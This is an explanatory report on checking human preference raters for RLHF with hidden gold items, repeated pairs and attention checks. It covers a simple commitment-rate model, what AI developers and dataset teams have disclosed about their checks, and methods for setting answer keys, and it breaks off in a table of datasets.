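# Checking preference raters with hidden gold items and repeated pairs

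## Why preference labels need hidden checks

A preference rater is a person paid to say which of two AI responses to the same prompt is better. Companies that develop language models collect tens of thousands of these judgments and train on them, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most of the judgments have no answer key, so an organisation cannot simply mark them right or wrong. Instead, it hides test items in the raters' work. Some are comparisons whose answer the organisation settled beforehand, and others are comparisons that the same rater has already judged.

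Preference labels need hidden checks partly because the workforce can be so large that the buyer will never meet most of the raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons that the chip maker NVIDIA released for training. Two outside firms recruited and managed the more than 6,400 raters, who came from 77 countries and regions.

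### From a rater's screen to a reward model

The guidelines for that dataset include a sample comparison in which the user asks who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. Response 1 says that Spain won, on 13 July in Munich. Response 2 says that England won, on 14 July in Berlin. The correct answer is Spain, on 14 July in Berlin. The rater uses a six-point scale to mark one response as "much better", "better" or "slightly better" than the other. The scale has no option for a tie, but there is a separate button for when neither response is valid. The rater then writes a justification of 10 to 50 words. According to the guidelines, Response 1 is better because it correctly answers the user's question, even though it contains two mistakes and Response 2 contains one.

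Other projects use different scales. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle, and OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used a nine-point confidence scale. The side of the scale a rater chooses matters most for checking their work.

The label then goes into a reward model, a model trained on preference data to score responses. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual method, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Write r₁ and r₂ for the scores of the two responses. The model assumes that

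probability of preferring Response 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

When two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, and the developer then trains the language model to write responses that score highly. The basic formula has no term for the rater, so an idle click affects the scores as much as a considered choice.

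### Four reasons for an unexpected label

A rater's preference for Response 2 in the football comparison could come from carelessness, lack of skill or a misread guideline. The rater may never have read the responses, or may have read them without knowing who won or looking it up. Or the rater may have counted the mistakes and chosen the response with one over the response with two, which is sensible but wrong under guidelines that ask for the overall impact of the errors, not their number.

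Raters can legitimately disagree because their tastes differ. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) quotes a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response discusses factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Some people want the long answer and some the short one, and neither group is making a mistake. Guidelines can also affect this kind of choice. Under the HelpSteer3 rules, raters who consider two responses tied should slightly prefer the shorter one. A rater following those rules who picks the long necklace answer may like detail, or may have forgotten the rule about ties.

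Much of what looks like rater error is a difference in taste. Zhang and colleagues took two datasets in which several people had judged each pair and found diverging preferences in about 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. When they sorted samples of these disagreements by hand, more than three quarters involved matters such as length, complexity or a prompt open to two readings. Factual errors and similar defects in the responses figured in 14% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. The percentages from the sorting are rough, because the three researchers who did it agreed with one another only moderately well. Even so, they suggest that an organisation that treats every dissenting label as an error will mostly be penalising raters for their preferences.

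Experts also disagree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental-health experts rated AI responses, and the intraclass correlation on one factor, the handling of boundaries, was 0.087. A value near 1 means that ratings depend mostly on the response, and a value near 0 means that they depend mostly on the rater. The experts disagreed because they applied different professional frameworks, not because they lacked skill.

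*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of annotator disagreement, distinguishes systematic from random variation. Taste and misreading are systematic, because the same rater tends to lean the same way each time. Carelessness is often random. Lack of skill can be random, if the rater guesses afresh each time, or systematic, if the rater holds a settled false belief.

None of this is visible in ordinary labels when only one person judges each pair, because a single label can't show whether another rater would agree or whether the same rater would make the same choice an hour later. Collecting only one label per pair is common. The OpenAI summarisation team usually did so to get through more comparisons. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) had to discard most of one dataset because most of its comparisons had only one labeller each.

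HelpSteer3 is an exception, with three to five raters per pair, but this is expensive. Extra labels show that raters disagree, but not why. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair. On the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The labels don't show whether the crowdworkers missed something on those pairs or the experts want different things from a response, and either may be true.

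### Gold items, repeated pairs and attention checks

A gold item is a comparison whose accepted answer the organisation set before the rater saw it. A repeated pair, or hidden duplicate, is a comparison that the same rater sees a second time without being told. "Planted item" covers both. An attention check is cruder, because its text includes an instruction to give a particular answer, such as "select Response 1". *DARC* (2026), a study of how to generate responses when users disagree, mixed both attention checks and gold items into its raters' work as separate tests, and used the gold items to verify that raters were following the rubric.

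The table sets the three devices against the four reasons.

| Reason for an unexpected label | Attention check | Gold item | Repeated pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Catches raters who do not read at all | Catches it | Catches it when the choices vary at random |
| Lack of skill | Misses it | Catches it if the item demands the skill | Catches guessing, misses a settled false belief |
| Misread guideline | Misses it | Catches it if the item turns on that rule | Misses it when the misreading is steady |
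| Legitimate taste | No bearing | Counts it as an error if the item is badly chosen | Leaves a stable taste unpunished |

A missed gold item shows that the rater departed from the accepted answer, but the reason may be any of the four. A repeated pair, by contrast, compares raters only with themselves, so it does not penalize unusual tastes but also cannot detect consistent error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. If each applies their own definition consistently, repeating pairs will not reveal the difference.

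Ghafouri and colleagues also describe a case that the four reasons do not quite cover, in which a rater has no preference to report. In one dataset, a person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers think the person had no real opinion about such a slight exchange, and they add that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks. That may be right, but an observer could not distinguish such scores from carelessness. A failed repeat therefore needs more interpretation than the table suggests.

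The vocabulary is not settled. Labelling platforms often call a gold item a honeypot, and Dataloop's *Honeypot Task* uses the word this way, for items with known answers hidden in the regular workflow. Others use the word more loosely, and related terms overlap. *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments* (Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues, 2021) groups "gold items or attention checks" together as ways of comparing answers with the truth. Readers should check whether "honeypot" in a vendor's document means a comparison that requires judgment or only an instruction to press a certain button, because passing the second kind of check proves much less.

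### The commitment rate

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose a deliberately simple model of how much a score on gold items reveals about a rater's care. On each comparison, the rater judges carefully with probability η (eta), called the commitment rate, and otherwise flips a coin. A careful judgment favours the first response with probability p, so p = 0.7 means that seven in ten careful people would choose it.

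Now take gold items so clear that every careful person gives the accepted answer. The rater can reach that answer through care, which happens with probability η and always succeeds, or through the coin, which happens with probability 1 − η and succeeds half the time. Gold accuracy, the share of gold items on which the rater gives an accepted answer, should therefore come out on average at

η × 1 + (1 − η) × 1/2 = 1/2 + η/2.

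A rater with η = 0.8 should score 90%, because out of 100 items they get 80 right by judgment and 10 of the other 20 by luck. A rater with η = 0.95 should score 97.5%. Liu, Wang and colleagues give the higher rate as an example of a target and the lower as an example of a threshold below which a rater might face a penalty.

Coin-flip guesses make bad raters look better than they are. Since η equals twice the accuracy minus one, a rater with 90% accuracy gave no attention to one comparison in five. Guessing also narrows the gap between raters. The two raters above differ by 15 points in η but by only 7.5 points in gold accuracy, so their expected scores on 40 gold items are 36 and 39.

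Ordinary labels alone cannot show how often raters pay attention. Under the same model, the chance that a rater picks the first response in an ordinary comparison is 1/2 + η(p − 1/2). Suppose one side gets 60% of the choices in a large batch of similar comparisons. Fully careful raters from a population that splits 60 to 40 would produce that share (η = 1, p = 0.6), but so would raters who pay attention a fifth of the time to pairs on which every careful person agrees (η = 0.2, p = 1). A gold item can distinguish these cases because the organisation has chosen it so that p is known.

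The model is weak because coin flips describe only one of the four reasons. If a rater takes care over every comparison but has misunderstood a rule that decides a tenth of the gold items, they miss that tenth and score 90%. The formula then gives η = 0.8, the same as for someone who ignores a fifth of the work. The model also assumes that η is the same for every comparison. A rater who reads short responses closely and skims long ones has no single commitment rate, and their score depends on how long the gold items are.

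### Where the methods came from

Preference rating took known-answer questions from crowdsourcing, in which requesters give small tasks to large numbers of people online. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Chris Callison-Burch and Mark Dredze as an example of mixing such questions into annotation work. By 2018, when Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues surveyed the field in *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, the technique was common and built into the CrowdFlower platform. The typical jobs were tagging pictures, transcribing and translating, and for many of them somebody could supply the correct answers. One image-labelling project got its reference answers from wheelchair users, as the experts on what the pictures showed. Ramírez and colleagues write that requesters plant known-answer questions, or gold items, "whenever the nature of the task allows it", a condition that was easy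 to meet in such work.

Survey researchers had earlier used repeated questions to find out whether people held an opinion at all. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times correlated only weakly. Converse concluded that many of them had no stable attitude to measure. Repeating a question doesn't require a correct answer to compare against, so this method is easier to apply to preference data than gold items are.

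Gold items are less reliable when a comparison has no clear correct answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) notes that its comparisons, unlike many machine learning tasks, had no unambiguous ground truth, and reports that the OpenAI researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four texts. In the 2020 summarisation work, where there were two texts to choose from, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time on the set used for their main measurement. If one researcher's answers had served as the gold key, the others would have failed about a quarter of the items, despite knowing the task as well as anyone. Agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons that they had discussed together, which suggests that establishing a gold answer takes deliberate work.

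Liu, Wang and colleagues quantify the loss. If an expert supplies the accepted answer and favours the first response with probability pₑ, the rater matches the expert with probability 1/2 + cη/2, where c = 4(p − 1/2)(pₑ − 1/2) for a single comparison. When both are certain and favour the same response, c is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. When each favours the same response with probability 0.8, c falls to 0.36. The rater with η = 0.8 then agrees with the expert 64.4% of the time and the rater with η = 0.95 agrees 67.1% of the time, so the gap between them shrinks from 7.5 percentage points to 2.7. If either the rater or the expert is evenly split, c is zero and even the most careful rater matches the expert only half the time.

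## What AI developers have disclosed about their checks

The most detailed public accounts of hidden test items come from two OpenAI papers, published in 2019 and 2023, and only the 2019 paper concerns preferences. The large developers have since disclosed less and less about the people who judge their models' responses. Most of the recent detail comes from research teams that release datasets. Companies that make labelling software describe its features at length, but those descriptions don't show whether or how anyone uses them.

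### OpenAI and Scale AI in 2019

For the experiments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, OpenAI bought judgments from Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Raters chose the best of four texts, such as the happiest continuation of a story or the best summary of a Reddit post. OpenAI gave Scale written instructions and about 100 example comparisons from its own researchers, and Scale handled quality control. Scale changed its usual system substantially because the tasks were subjective and OpenAI wanted answers very quickly.

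Scale first taught the task to a few raters it trusted, who labeled a large set of samples. It kept the samples on which several of them agreed as test items. During the main collection, freelancers saw these test items mixed in with the real ones. Scale kept a running estimate of how well each freelancer did on the tests and adjusted the mix accordingly. The chance that the next item would be a test depended partly on how much Scale trusted that person with that category of item. Raters it trusted less presumably saw more tests, but the paper does not say so, and gives neither the rates nor the pass mark. Scale dropped freelancers who did badly. It also sometimes checked quality against a small number of gold labels from the OpenAI researchers.

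OpenAI then measured how good the resulting data was. It had sent 5% of all queries to five different raters, and two of the paper's authors later labelled a sample of 100 of those queries. The figures are the percentage of cases in which two people picked the same text out of four.

| Who is compared | Happiest continuation | Best summary |
|---|---|---|
| Two random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two raters | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
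| An author and a rater | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
| Two authors | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |

With four options, two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. The raters' 38% agreement is therefore only about a sixth of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and the authors' 62% is about halfway.

On summaries, raters agreed with each other more often than they agreed with the authors. A shared shortcut could explain this, and the paper reports that some raters looked for copied sentences to verify a summary's accuracy quickly. If Scale's trusted raters used the same shortcut, the test items could not reveal it, because other raters who used it would pass. This reading is tentative because the margins of error are wide and the paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and raters, which contradicts its appendix.

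The appendix also describes some practical difficulties. Scale drew its test items from the language model as it was before training, so raters could not tell them from real items at first, but the difference became visible as training changed the model's writing. An earlier version of the task used ratings from 1 to 10, which made poor raters harder to catch. Two good raters often used the scale differently, and when most scores were 7 or 8, simple strategies could get past the filter. The published label counts also leave out both the answers to test items and the discarded work of weak raters. On a short training run, these extra labels could easily outnumber the ones OpenAI used.

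### Screening and monitoring for PRM800K

An appendix to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller account of its checks, though for a different kind of label. The OpenAI team was building PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 judgments on individual steps of mathematical solutions. Labelers read a solution written by a language model and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. They did not compare responses or express preferences.

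That difference makes gold answers much easier to establish. In one of the paper's sample problems, the working reaches 5x = 6x − 14, so x is 14. If the next line gave x as 7, every competent labeler should reject it, whatever their taste. The researchers still allowed for some judgment by identifying, for each quality-control question, which steps a labeler could reasonably call incorrect. They then assessed whether labelers consistently marked those steps.

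OpenAI required labelers to answer 30 such questions and agree with the gold labels at least 75% of the time before they could join the main phase of the project. Both the number of questions and the percentage affect how often a test like this admits a weak labeler or turns away a good one.

In each of the main phase's ten rounds, the researchers designated another 10 to 20 problems as quality-control questions and served them at random while labelers worked. They used the results to remove labelers whose quality had "slipped too far" and to write teaching material about common mistakes. They left the quality-control labels out of training.

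Lightman and colleagues do not report how many people failed the screening, how often working labelers met hidden questions, or what later score led to removal. The sequence of screening, continuous testing and teaching would suit preference work too. The 75% bar may not, because a careful preference rater can miss a badly chosen gold item over a difference in taste, which has no bearing on whether algebra is correct.

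### What the large model developers report

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the public documents for six families of language models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The survey covered, among other things, how each company chose and prepared its raters and whether it filtered their judgments.

The early papers differ sharply in the checks they describe. In 2022, OpenAI described about 40 contractors selected partly by comparing their preference rankings with those of its researchers. This tested them against known answers, but before the work rather than during it. That same year, Anthropic's researchers looked for the most prolific workers on a crowdsourcing site and wrote that they did not filter on agreement "or other direct measures of label quality". In 2023, Meta described a multi-step assessment for Llama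 2 covering grammar, reading comprehension and sensitive topics. Chalkidis links those tests to the people who wrote example responses, but could not establish whether preference raters took them.

Chalkidis found no information about how Google or Alibaba screened raters for the other three families. The more open companies also disclosed less in later documents. OpenAI added nothing about its raters after the 2022 paper, and Anthropic states that outside data-work platforms engage and manage the workers for Claude 3 and Claude 4. Chalkidis suggests possible reasons, including commercial secrecy, a shift of attention to reasoning and other new abilities, and the growing use of AI feedback in place of human labels. Since 2023, journalists have reported on outsourced labelling work, much of it in the Global South, which the surveyed documents do not acknowledge.

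The survey records no rate of gold items, no pass mark for hidden tests and no use of repeated pairs for any of the six families. But its questionnaire had no question that named hidden items, and its most recent document is the one for GPT-5, from August 2025. A company that discloses no checks may still have them. A vendor may run them on the company's behalf, in which case the company may not know how many test items its raters saw. The 2019 OpenAI paper notes that Scale did not normally expose such details to customers.

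### Datasets released since 2024

Among recent preference datasets, Community Alignment has the most specific published checks. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes how 3,603 people in five countries chose among four model responses. The instructions told them to rely only on their own opinions, so the team could not call any choice between reasonable responses wrong. It therefore used tests in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. A request for a high-school science essay might come with an essay, a recipe, a joke and a text about booking a Mediterranean cruise. The paper calls these attention tests, but they are very easy gold items because they contain no instruction to the rater.

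Each rater first completed ten training tasks, and 9.4% of the tasks in this phase were tests. The team removed anyone who failed two or more. It also divided raters into queues of 500, each from one country and language, and let a queue move on to the main collection only when its members had collectively passed at least 85% of their tests. At that rate of testing, ten tasks contain about one test on average, so many raters may never have seen a second test to fail, unless the paper counts each turn of a conversation as a task.

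The paper describes no planted items in the main phase. Instead, the team asked for a written justification with 28% of the judgments, and auditors read a sample of the justifications. The team removed raters who repeatedly wrote poor justifications, pasted in text or seemed to be using AI tools. Over the whole project, it removed more than 350 people who had failed multiple checks. A justification can show that someone read the responses even when their choice is unusual, which is useful in a dataset meant to capture differences of opinion. But auditors need time to read justifications and can disagree about which ones are poor.

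Hidden tests can also be too predictable if they all have the same correct answer. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected ratings of how harmful images were, not preferences, and gave each rater five harmless test images alongside 50 real ones. One test paired the prompt "Photo of an Irish dog" with a photo of an Irish dog. Since a rater who marked everything as harmless would pass all five, the researchers also flagged anyone who chose "Not harmful" more than 35 times. They also flagged raters who finished in under 20 minutes or wrote fewer than two comments. Someone read each flagged rater's raw answers before deciding whether to remove that rater, and could excuse a mistake on a test image if the rater had chosen "Unsure" or explained the choice.

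NVIDIA's datasets rely on agreement between raters. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), in which people scored responses on a five-point scale, Scale AI had at least two people review every annotation. It removed work by raters who consistently disagreed with others or whom it deemed "untrusted", a term not defined in the description of this step. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues kept the three judgments of each comparison that agreed best, and dropped the comparison if even those three were more than two points apart. They report very high agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But they calculated this after discarding the dissenting judgments, so it is poor evidence of how carefully people worked. They attribute the agreement partly to the removal of "under-performing annotators", but their account of the data collection doesn't explain how the two vendors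 identified them.

Agreement filters discard honest differences of opinion along with careless answers. *Omni-Reward* (2025) used a small group of PhD students as raters and still lost 15% of its samples because the raters could not agree on a preferred response. Inattention is unlikely to explain most of those disagreements.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026) checks individual raters without an answer key. Raters explain every judgment in writing, and a language model scores how specific each explanation is. The researchers then review raters whose explanations are often flagged and, if they confirm the problem, delete everything those raters submitted. This avoids the difficulty of choosing gold answers, but it tests how well raters write more directly than how well they choose.

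Repeated pairs rarely appear in these disclosures. The descriptions of quality control for OpenAI's two projects and for Community Alignment do not mention showing anyone the same item twice.

### What labelling platforms offer

Software makers describe hidden items in more practical terms, but in manuals and advertisements rather than reports of results. Dataloop has customers put their honeypots in a folder of that name and lets them use the standard scoring function or write their own. The company distinguishes honeypot tasks from qualification tasks, which test people before they start.

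CVAT's *Introducing Honeypots* announces a similar feature for labelling images, with the reuse of expert-labelled images as its selling point. In CVAT's example, experts have labelled 100 of a medical project's 10,000 images. Showing each of those 100 five to ten times gives 500 to 1,000 showings, or 5 to 10% coverage, without further expert work. The extra showings provide more evidence about the labellers, but they still cover only 100 different problems. CVAT gives no measurements of how well the method works.

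The manual for the annotation tool Potato has the most detail. Potato's *Quality Control Features* treats attention checks and gold items separately. With its sample settings, the software inserts an attention check every 10 items, warns a rater after two failures and blocks them after five. It can also fail any check answered in under three seconds. Gold items appear every 20 items, and the software flags raters who score below 70% once they have answered ten, so a rater completes about 200 items before their gold score is first evaluated. By default, only the administrator sees the results. The manual gives no evidence for these numbers, so a project should treat them as placeholders.

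Potato can also turn an item into a gold item automatically if at least three raters have judged it and all agree. It then grades later raters against that answer. It excludes automated annotators from the count, because tools that draw on the same reference data may make the same mistakes. As gold items are added over time, a rater's total score depends partly on when they joined, so the manual advises comparing raters on the original gold items, which are the same for everyone.

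This feature is risky for preferences because careful people can disagree. Suppose seven in ten careful people prefer the first response to a prompt. Three careful raters will all choose the first response with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and all choose the second with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%, so the software would adopt an answer 37% of the time. Among careful raters who see the item later, three in ten will fail it if the software adopted the first response, and seven in ten will if it adopted the second.

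Potato's list of five quality-control features does not include repeated items. Anyone who wants them would probably have to add the duplicates to the data and compare the answers themselves.

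## Deciding the correct answer when comparisons are subjective

A gold item is only as reliable as its key, the answer the organisation accepts as correct. Potato's automatic method takes the key from any three raters who agree, which is quick but often produces a key that many careful people would reject. An organisation can instead ask experts, collect many more votes, damage one response on purpose, look for a mistake that anyone can check, or use the pairs on which a reward model's scores differ most. These methods differ in cost, and each tends to produce a different kind of wrong key.

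### Why one researcher's choice is a weak key

The simplest answer key is the opinion of whoever runs the project, but OpenAI's summarisation work shows how unreliable that would be. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports how often two people chose the same summary of a Reddit post, excluding comparisons on which either was indifferent. When the same model had written both summaries, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (standard error 4 points), and hired labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points). The difference may be due to chance.

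Agreement among researchers depended heavily on the comparison. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, which were two summaries sampled from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, which paired a model's summary with one written by a person. Agreement reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed with each other.

Suppose that a share q of the researchers takes the majority side on every comparison. Two researchers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 73% when q is about 0.84. If one researcher's answers were used as the key, the key would have the minority answer on about one item in six. A rater who always gave the majority answer would score 84%, and the commitment rate η calculated from that score would be 0.68, as if the rater had ignored nearly a third of the work.

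The same 73% could also arise if researchers were unanimous on 46% of the comparisons and evenly split on the other 54%. Nearly half of the comparisons would then make excellent gold items and the rest would be useless, but you couldn't tell which were which from one person's choices.

### Independent experts who agree

The usual remedy is to have several people judge each candidate gold item separately and keep it only if they all agree. They should not see one another's choices or the item author's intended answer. *BenchPreS* (2026) used three annotators in this way to decide whether an AI assistant should apply a remembered user preference in a particular message. The cases it dropped included distinctive formatting styles, which some annotators found easier to read and others thought out of place in formal writing.

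Requiring researchers to agree unanimously on an answer is a weaker safeguard than it appears. If every comparison divides researchers 84 to 16, three of them will agree on 59.5% of candidates, and fewer than 1% of the answers they agree on will be the minority answer. They will agree on the same share in the mixed case, but nearly a quarter of those candidates will be evenly split pairs on which they agreed by chance. An organisation cannot tell from the agreement rate which case it is in. In the mixed case, using five researchers would cut the share of evenly split pairs to about 7%.

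*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the best guide to costs. It describes how the AI company Skywork assembled its human-verified comparisons. Annotators had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could consult language models but not rely on them fully, and they discarded pairs they could not decide. Each comparison took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. At 5 minutes and $0.70 per comparison, if three judges agreed on 59.5% of candidates, each item kept would take about 25 minutes of their combined time and cost about $3.50, and specialists would charge more.

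When people judged the same comparisons again without language-model tools, they matched the verified answer on only 81% of the objective ones and 76% of the subjective ones. Careful raters would therefore fail about a fifth of the items in a gold set drawn at random from that collection.

Experts are most likely to make the same mistakes as each other, because they share training and habits. Jha's comparison showed that two experts can agree with each other and still differ from two crowdworkers who also agree. Discussion can recover some rejected candidates, as OpenAI's 95% figure suggests, but people may also defer to a senior colleague, so the organisation should record everyone's first answer.

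An answer key can also become wrong when someone edits the item afterwards. *PairPref* (2026) uses pairs of situations, one in which a remembered preference should guide an assistant's reply and one in which it should not. It revised the wording in 107 of 200 pairs before two annotators checked them. The annotators confirmed the original answer for 180 pairs, but for 16 of the revised pairs, both found that the correct answer had reversed. Any change to a prompt or response therefore requires a new judgment of the correct answer.

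Gold items chosen at random resemble the ordinary work, but they also include ambiguous texts, which remain ambiguous after an expert approves their labels. For *MultiProSE* (2025), an Arabic dataset of propaganda, sentiment and emotion labels, the team drew about 400 texts at random, 5% of the collection, and had two language experts review their labels.

### A large majority of earlier raters

When many people have already judged the same comparison, their votes provide an answer key at no extra cost. However, a majority vote among only a few people improves little on one person's judgment. In OpenAI's summarisation data, taking the most common answer of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers only from 72% to 77%.

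Larger votes are better at screening out comparisons on which careful people disagree. Suppose 70% of careful people favour the first response. If the organisation asks ten of them and requires nine to agree, the comparison has about a 15% chance of passing. If the organisation asks 20 and requires 18 to agree, the chance falls to about 3.5%. But this takes 20 judgments for each candidate, and many projects pay for only one per comparison.

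Adding more votes won't correct a mistake that most raters make. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, added hidden instructions telling language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the responses, and the researchers carefully marked a sample of 300 for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the response sounded confident. If most raters believe a confidently stated falsehood, an answer key set by majority vote will count their answer as correct and fail a rater who looked up the facts.

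The same problem occurs in translation research. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) cites earlier studies in which crowdworkers tolerated subtle errors that professional translators rejected, and professionals could tell human from machine translations when crowdworkers could not. Answer keys set by majority vote are therefore safest for faults that an ordinary reader notices.

### Responses damaged on purpose

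An organisation can set the correct answer without asking anyone which response is better if it deliberately makes one of them worse. Researchers who evaluate machine translation have done this since at least 2013. In *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues had workers use a slider to rate translations shown one per screen, in tasks of 100. Each task contained 70 genuine machine translations, damaged copies of ten of them, exact repeats of another ten, and ten human translations of sentences whose machine translations were also in the task. At least 40 other items separated each damaged copy, repeat or human translation from the machine translation it was paired with.

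A program damaged the translations differently depending on what the workers were judging. For tasks about meaning, it deleted a run of words in proportion to the translation's length. For example, it deleted one word from a translation of two or three words, four words from a translation of 9 to 15 words, and a fifth of the words from translations of more than 20 words. Smaller deletions had not worked reliably in early trials. For tasks about fluency, the program copied two words to another place in the sentence, away from the originals and from the sentence's beginning and end.

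A worker passed if they marked damaged copies down by clearly more than their own scores varied between exact repeats. Graham and colleagues checked this for each worker with a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which assesses whether one set of numbers tends to be larger than another, and kept workers with a p-value below 0.05. Because the test compares each worker's scores only with that worker's other scores, harsh and lenient raters can both pass.

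Workers who passed supplied between 35% and 73% of the tasks, depending on the language and the question. The researchers thought some honest workers might fail, so they refused payment only to those who were almost certainly gaming the system. The pass rate also depends heavily on the choice of statistical test. When Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013) used the first version of the design in *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, 13.1% of workers passed one test and 35.7% passed another on the same data.

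The method remains in use. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019) reports that workers who passed the checks contributed almost exactly half of 13,214 assessments. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), repeats and damaged items make up about 20% of each task. *Findings of the First Workshop on Simulating Conversational Intelligence in Chat* (2024) describes the wider rating method as part of an evaluation of chat systems.

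Making gold items by damaging a response needs some adaptation for preference work, because raters see two responses side by side. A damaged copy next to its original looks like a test, and the damage is easy to spot. Pairing the damaged copy with a different model's response hides it better, but the damaged copy can then no longer be assumed to be the wrong choice, since the other response may have worse faults. Deleting text is also a risky way to damage chatbot responses, because cutting a fifth of a rambling answer may improve it.

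A gold item is less subjective if one of its two responses was written for another prompt. Hosking and colleagues paired a model's answer with the same model's answer to a different request, and raters gave the misplaced answer the lower score more than 97% of the time. Such items catch raters who do not read, but nearly everyone else passes. The raters also marked the misplaced answers down for factual errors and self-contradiction, which do not depend on the prompt, so their bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgments of specific errors.

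Small changes to clear examples can also produce gold items for subjective judgments. *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019), a collection of headlines labelled for emotion, took unambiguous real headlines and changed the words that determined the answer, such as replacing "happy" in "Djokovic happy to carry on cruising" with another emotion. It used 1,100 test questions in the first phase and required annotators to get 95% right. The equivalent for preferences would be to reverse one decisive fact in an otherwise good response.

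*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) uses a weaker form of the same idea that needs no answer key for individual items. It pairs responses from a stronger and a weaker model. If careful people prefer the stronger model's response 70% of the time on average, a rater with commitment rate η should choose it with probability 1/2 + 0.2η. A rater with η = 0.8 would choose it 66% of the time, and one with η = 0.95 would choose it 69% of the time. Telling them apart would take thousands of judgments, so the method suits products with many active users better than a short rating contract.

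### Checkable breaches of an instruction or a fact

Some comparisons have an answer that anyone can verify. If the user asks for a reply in French and one response is in English, or asks for the capital of Australia and one response names Sydney, the organisation can write down the correct answer and the reason for it. This takes an author and a checker a few minutes per item.

A mistake does not by itself decide which response is better. In the Euro 2024 comparison from the HelpSteer3 guidelines, the preferred response has two mistakes and the other has one. Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered raters' overall scores much less than refusing to answer did. A rater may notice an error and still prefer the response that contains it. The gold answer is valid only if the guidelines say that this kind of mistake is decisive and the other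 response has no comparable flaw.

Raters also find some breaches much easier to see than others. In the same study, agreement (where 1 is perfect) was 0.94 on whether a response refused the request and 0.64 on whether it was factually wrong. Someone who writes a gold item and checks only the planted error may miss an unintended error in the response meant to win. Facts also go out of date, so an item about who currently holds an office needs an expiry date.

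Ghafouri and colleagues made a coding scheme for a different purpose, but it also works well for screening draft gold items. They called a response clearly good if they could find no reasonable criticism of it, clearly bad if it failed in a way that any attentive reader would notice, and subjective if they could argue convincingly for both a high and a low rating. A draft gold item should pair a clearly good response with a clearly bad one.

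This rules out most comparisons that involve a refusal. Zhang and colleagues found that raters disagreed about which of two refusals was better in 20% of the disputed pairs sampled from one dataset. In their example, the prompt asks why Latinos are privileged. One response says that Latinos, like everyone, can experience both privilege and oppression, and the other apologises and corrects the question's assumption.

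### A reward model's most certain pairs

Writing items by hand is slow, so Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, let a reward model search for them. The model scores the two responses, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into an estimated probability P̂ that people prefer the first. The certainty of the pair is

c = |P̂ − 1/2|.

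A one-point lead gives P̂ = 0.73 and c = 0.23, and a four-point lead gives P̂ = 0.98 and c = 0.48. The paper's appendix doubles c so that it runs from 0 to 1, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The organisation calculates c for every unlabelled comparison, selects those with the highest values and uses the model's preferred response as the correct answer. This requires only a little computing time.

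To see whether certain pairs have predictable answers, researchers compared the predictions of a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, with the existing answers in six datasets.

| Dataset | Source of the existing answers |
|---|---|
| Summarize from Feedback (OpenAI) | Labelers' choices between summaries |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Annotators' choices for helpfulness or harmlessness |
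| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety labels, with the safe response counted as better |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's ratings, the top response against a random lower one |
| RewardBench | Existing test sets for chat, safety and reasoning |
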